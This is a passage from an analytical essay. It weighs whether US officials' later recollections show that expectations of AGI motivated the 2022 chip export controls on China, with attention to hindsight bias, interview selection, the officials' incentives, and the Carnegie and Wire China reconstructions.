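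Later research mostly supports hindsight bias. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found it again in the same kind of test, where people recall their own earlier judgments. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, used 890 people to repeat a different experiment from Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975), in which people judged how likely the outcome of a historical episode had been. The average effect in the repeat was 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 73 percent of the people who knew the outcome would have rated it likelier than the average person who didn't. Two other attempts to repeat the 1975 paper failed, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025) in *Hindsight Bias*, but neither tested whether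 people remember their own forecasts correctly.

Students also have little at stake. In a chapter on hindsight in intelligence work, the CIA (1999) predicted that the bias would be stronger in foreign affairs professionals, because their careers and self-esteem depend on having judged well. The evidence for that was thin. When several analysts were asked to recall numerical estimates they had made, the results leaned in the expected direction but "were not clear-cut". The chapter has stronger evidence that the bias is hard to correct. It describes experiments in which psychologists warned participants about the bias and told them to correct for it, but the participants couldn't.

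### What officials have learned since 2022

Classic hindsight bias requires a known outcome, and the outcome of AGI isn't known yet. But the officials do know that ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the first rules and that models kept improving as companies used more compute. The memories most at risk of distortion are therefore the ones that fit these later events: Sullivan's conviction before ChatGPT that AI would transform everything, Chhabra's recollection that language models were a big focus in 2022, and McGuire's theory that the scaling laws would hold. An official who gave that theory a 30 percent chance at the time could now sincerely remember having thought it likely.

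A memory of expecting AGI by a certain year is less exposed to hindsight bias, but the bias can still distort it. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) describe earlier research in which people's memories of their estimates shifted even when they had learned the facts only about other, related things. Watching language models improve might similarly change what an official remembers thinking about AGI.

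Knowing the outcome also changes which evidence seems to have mattered. The CIA chapter describes an experiment in which people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Readers who were not told the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. The reported outcome also strongly affected which facts readers considered relevant. GPT-3 and the scaling-laws paper now look like the obvious signals of 2020, but a reader at the time could weigh them against contrary evidence, including CSET's own warning that the growth in compute was unsustainable.

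McGuire's modesty is some protection against hindsight bias, though less than it first appears. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of what they had expected moved towards the outcome, even though they rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened. So a person can say that nobody could have been sure and still exaggerate how much he expected what happened. The CIA chapter recommends asking whether the opposite outcome would have been a surprise. McGuire passes that test, because he remembers scaling as a strong possibility with no guarantee, so by his own account he wouldn't have been astonished if AI had stalled.

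### Carrying a date back in time

Even an accurate memory can mislead a listener who applies a later forecast to an earlier year. In March 2025, Buchanan told Klein that AGI was quite likely during Trump's presidency, which had three years and ten months left. On 7 October 2022, January 2029 was more than six years away.

Six years is still a short timeline, but we can infer that Buchanan had one when BIS published the first rules only if his expected date for AGI stayed fixed while the models changed.

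| | Expected date for AGI in October 2022 | What changed afterwards | View in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 2028 | Nothing | Quite likely by January 2029 |
| Official B | 2045 | Moved the date forward by 17 years after seeing newer models | Quite likely by January 2029 |
| Official C | None | First settled on a date in 2024 | Quite likely by January 2029 |

All three could have given Klein the same answer, but only Official A had a short timeline in October 2022. Buchanan hasn't said which of them he resembles. His remark that the trend was clearer in 2025 than in 2023 and 2024 is consistent with B, C, or a less confident version of A. Chhabra's forecast of transformative AI within three years raises the same problem, because the end of that period, September 2028, was almost six years away when the controls began.

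It would be a worse mistake to assume that in October 2022 Buchanan already expected AGI within "the next couple of years" than to assume he already expected it by the date his later remark implies. The first assumption would mean he expected AGI by late 2024, but he did not expect it while he was in office.

### Who gives interviews

Most of the people who now talk about AGI and the controls were on one side of an argument inside the government. According to Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia's history of Biden's China strategy (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department were on that side, while the Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and, most vocally, the Treasury were on the other. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury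 officials also doubted that the United States could slow China down, because they expected it to catch up regardless.

Podcast hosts who are interested in AGI invite guests who will discuss it, and then ask them about it. AI podcasts have little reason to invite officials from the Treasury or the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. An Energy Department official may have supported the controls because of warhead design, which Chhabra considers a secondary reason.

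If officials who expected AGI soon are more likely to give interviews, their view can seem much more common than it was. Suppose that 40 officials shaped the policy and that five of them expected AGI soon. If four of those five give interviews but only one in ten of the others does, the public hears from four officials who expected AGI soon and three or four who did not. Those who expected it would be an eighth of the officials but at least half of those interviewed.

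### A policy still in dispute

Several of these witnesses are also trying to save the policy they describe. In August 2025 the Trump administration dropped its own ban on selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Nvidia then began asking to sell a reduced version of the far more powerful B300. Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". That month McGuire co-wrote a Washington Post article whose headline called Trump's reversal a "historic blunder". The argument over the H200 followed in December and continued into 2026.

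An official who can say he saw AI coming before ChatGPT has more authority when he warns about the next chip. It is less clear that he gains by saying he acted because of AGI, since that would invite ridicule from people who think AGI is hype and help Beijing argue that the military reason was a pretext. Chhabra and Buchanan have different incentives because of their ties to Anthropic, so self-interest is not a reason to discount every official's recollections by the same amount.

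A Trump official pointed out to The Wire China that his administration had at least restricted the H20, a chip that Biden's had left uncontrolled. Biden's officials answered that they would have banned it eventually. Nobody can test that claim. It may be true, but people easily come to believe this sort of thing about themselves.

Dean Ball, a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan who left government in August 2025, doubts the military explanation altogether. He called it "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He argues that the Chinese military will use AI with or without the H20, and that the controls are really about economic competition. Ball has a side in the dispute too, and he offered no evidence about the meetings of 2021 and 2022. But he raises a possible commercial motive, besides AGI and military power. Officials would have had good reason to keep such a motive quiet,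 because Washington has always denied using export controls for economic leverage.

### Documents that outsiders cannot read

The best evidence about motive may be an internal strategy paper that the public hasn't seen. A former senior White House official told Carnegie that the NSC's technology staff set out their approach in the paper in the summer of 2021, and that the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that settles national security policy, approved it.

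That paper predates ChatGPT by more than a year, so hindsight can't have affected it. It was also written for colleagues, without the need to consider how companies or Beijing would react. If it argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, the case that short timelines drove the controls would be much stronger. If it discussed only logistics, cyberattacks and weapons, its omission of AGI would be stronger evidence against that case than the same omission in a published rule. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because by Buchanan's account the group also had sceptics to persuade inside the government.

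Secrecy makes the recollections harder to refute, but it also prevents officials from proving the accurate ones. An official who did write about AGI in 2021 may not be allowed to quote what he wrote.

### Reasons to believe them anyway

Several people tell overlapping stories, which would be strong evidence if they were independent. Suppose each of five witnesses is twice as likely to tell a story if it is true as if it is false. Their agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the story by $2^5$, or 32, if they are independent, but only by 2 if they all took the story from one another. Buchanan, Chhabra, McGuire and Sullivan worked closely together, so the multiplier for their agreement is closer to 2 than to 32. Estevez came from a different background and explained the policy differently, but he shared their belief that AI would help China's military and that restricting chips would slow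 it. That belief is therefore the best-supported part of the story.

Some of what the officials say is also awkward for them. Sullivan admits that the original test for chips didn't make sense. Chhabra says nuclear modelling wasn't on a scale the controls would really affect, which undercuts a reason BIS gave in the rule itself. People rarely invent admissions like these. But Chhabra's could also serve another interest, because it presents AI as the real purpose of the controls, which wouldn't embarrass someone at an AI company.

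The early writings are stronger evidence than the later recollections because nobody can revise them. But they confirm only a belief that computing power was important, not a view about when AGI would arrive.

### Two outside reconstructions

Journalists and historians can compare witnesses' accounts and seek out people who don't volunteer theirs. For its reconstruction, published in September 2025, The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations, many of whom spoke anonymously. Chivvis and Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for their history, published in March 2026, and checked the officials' accounts against public statements and press reports. They warn that some "self-aggrandizements" may remain.

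Reporting turns up facts that participants have little reason to offer. One person told The Wire China that in 2023 Raimondo's Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the White House and three other agencies refused. That December, Raimondo said publicly that China could not be allowed to get these chips.

| Reason or influence | Carnegie Endowment | The Wire China |
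|---|---|---|
| Keeping America's lead in AI | Yes, from interviews | Yes |
| The strength of China's military | Yes, from interviews | Yes |
| More compute yields better AI | Yes, from one interview | Not given as a reason |
| The race to AGI | One sentence, with no interview cited | Not mentioned |
| China's reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 | Helped to decide the timing | Helped to decide the timing |
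| Nvidia's plans to begin full production of the H100 | Not given as a reason | Helped to decide the timing |

Carnegie's sentence about AGI is the most direct statement in either account that AGI was among the reasons for the controls, but as it stands it is weak evidence. Chivvis and Hsia write that, according to Biden officials, restrictions on technology would be an essential tool for winning "the race to artificial general intelligence". Their note for the sentence gives the title of a White House summary of Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping on 14 November 2022, but links to a McKinsey page explaining what AGI is. The meeting took place five weeks after BIS issued the rules, and a definition of AGI isn't evidence of motive. The notes just before and after it cite interviews from September 2025, so Chivvis and Hsia may have heard the claim from an official and attached the wrong reference.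 Or they may have used a phrase that was common by 2026 to describe a more general ambition to lead in AI.

The claim about compute has a better source, though only one. A former White House official told Carnegie on 3 September 2025 that the NSC team assumed an exponential relationship between computing power and what AI can do. The team therefore expected small restrictions at "the start of the scaling curve" to have large effects later, and thought it important to move fast. This closely matches McGuire's account. Because the official is anonymous, readers can't tell whether this is a new witness or someone already heard on podcasts, and Carnegie thanks Sullivan, Chhabra and McGuire for their help. Carnegie's reconstruction also isn't independent of The Wire China's, which it cites for several points, including CSET's influence and Raimondo's views.

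Biden does not feature much in the other recollections, but Carnegie cites two former White House officials who said he sided with the NSC because he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. This military reason, reported at second hand, required no opinion about AGI.

Neither reconstruction describes an argument over when AGI would come. The Treasury and the NSC disagreed about whether China could be slowed and whether its dependence on American chips was worth preserving. According to Carnegie, a first plan was ready in late 2021, but senior officials deliberated over it until October 2022. Someone who thought AGI was perhaps six years away would have had reason to resent losing most of a year. The officials who spoke to Carnegie and The Wire China attributed the urgency to the scaling curve, the H100 and the missiles China fired around Taiwan.
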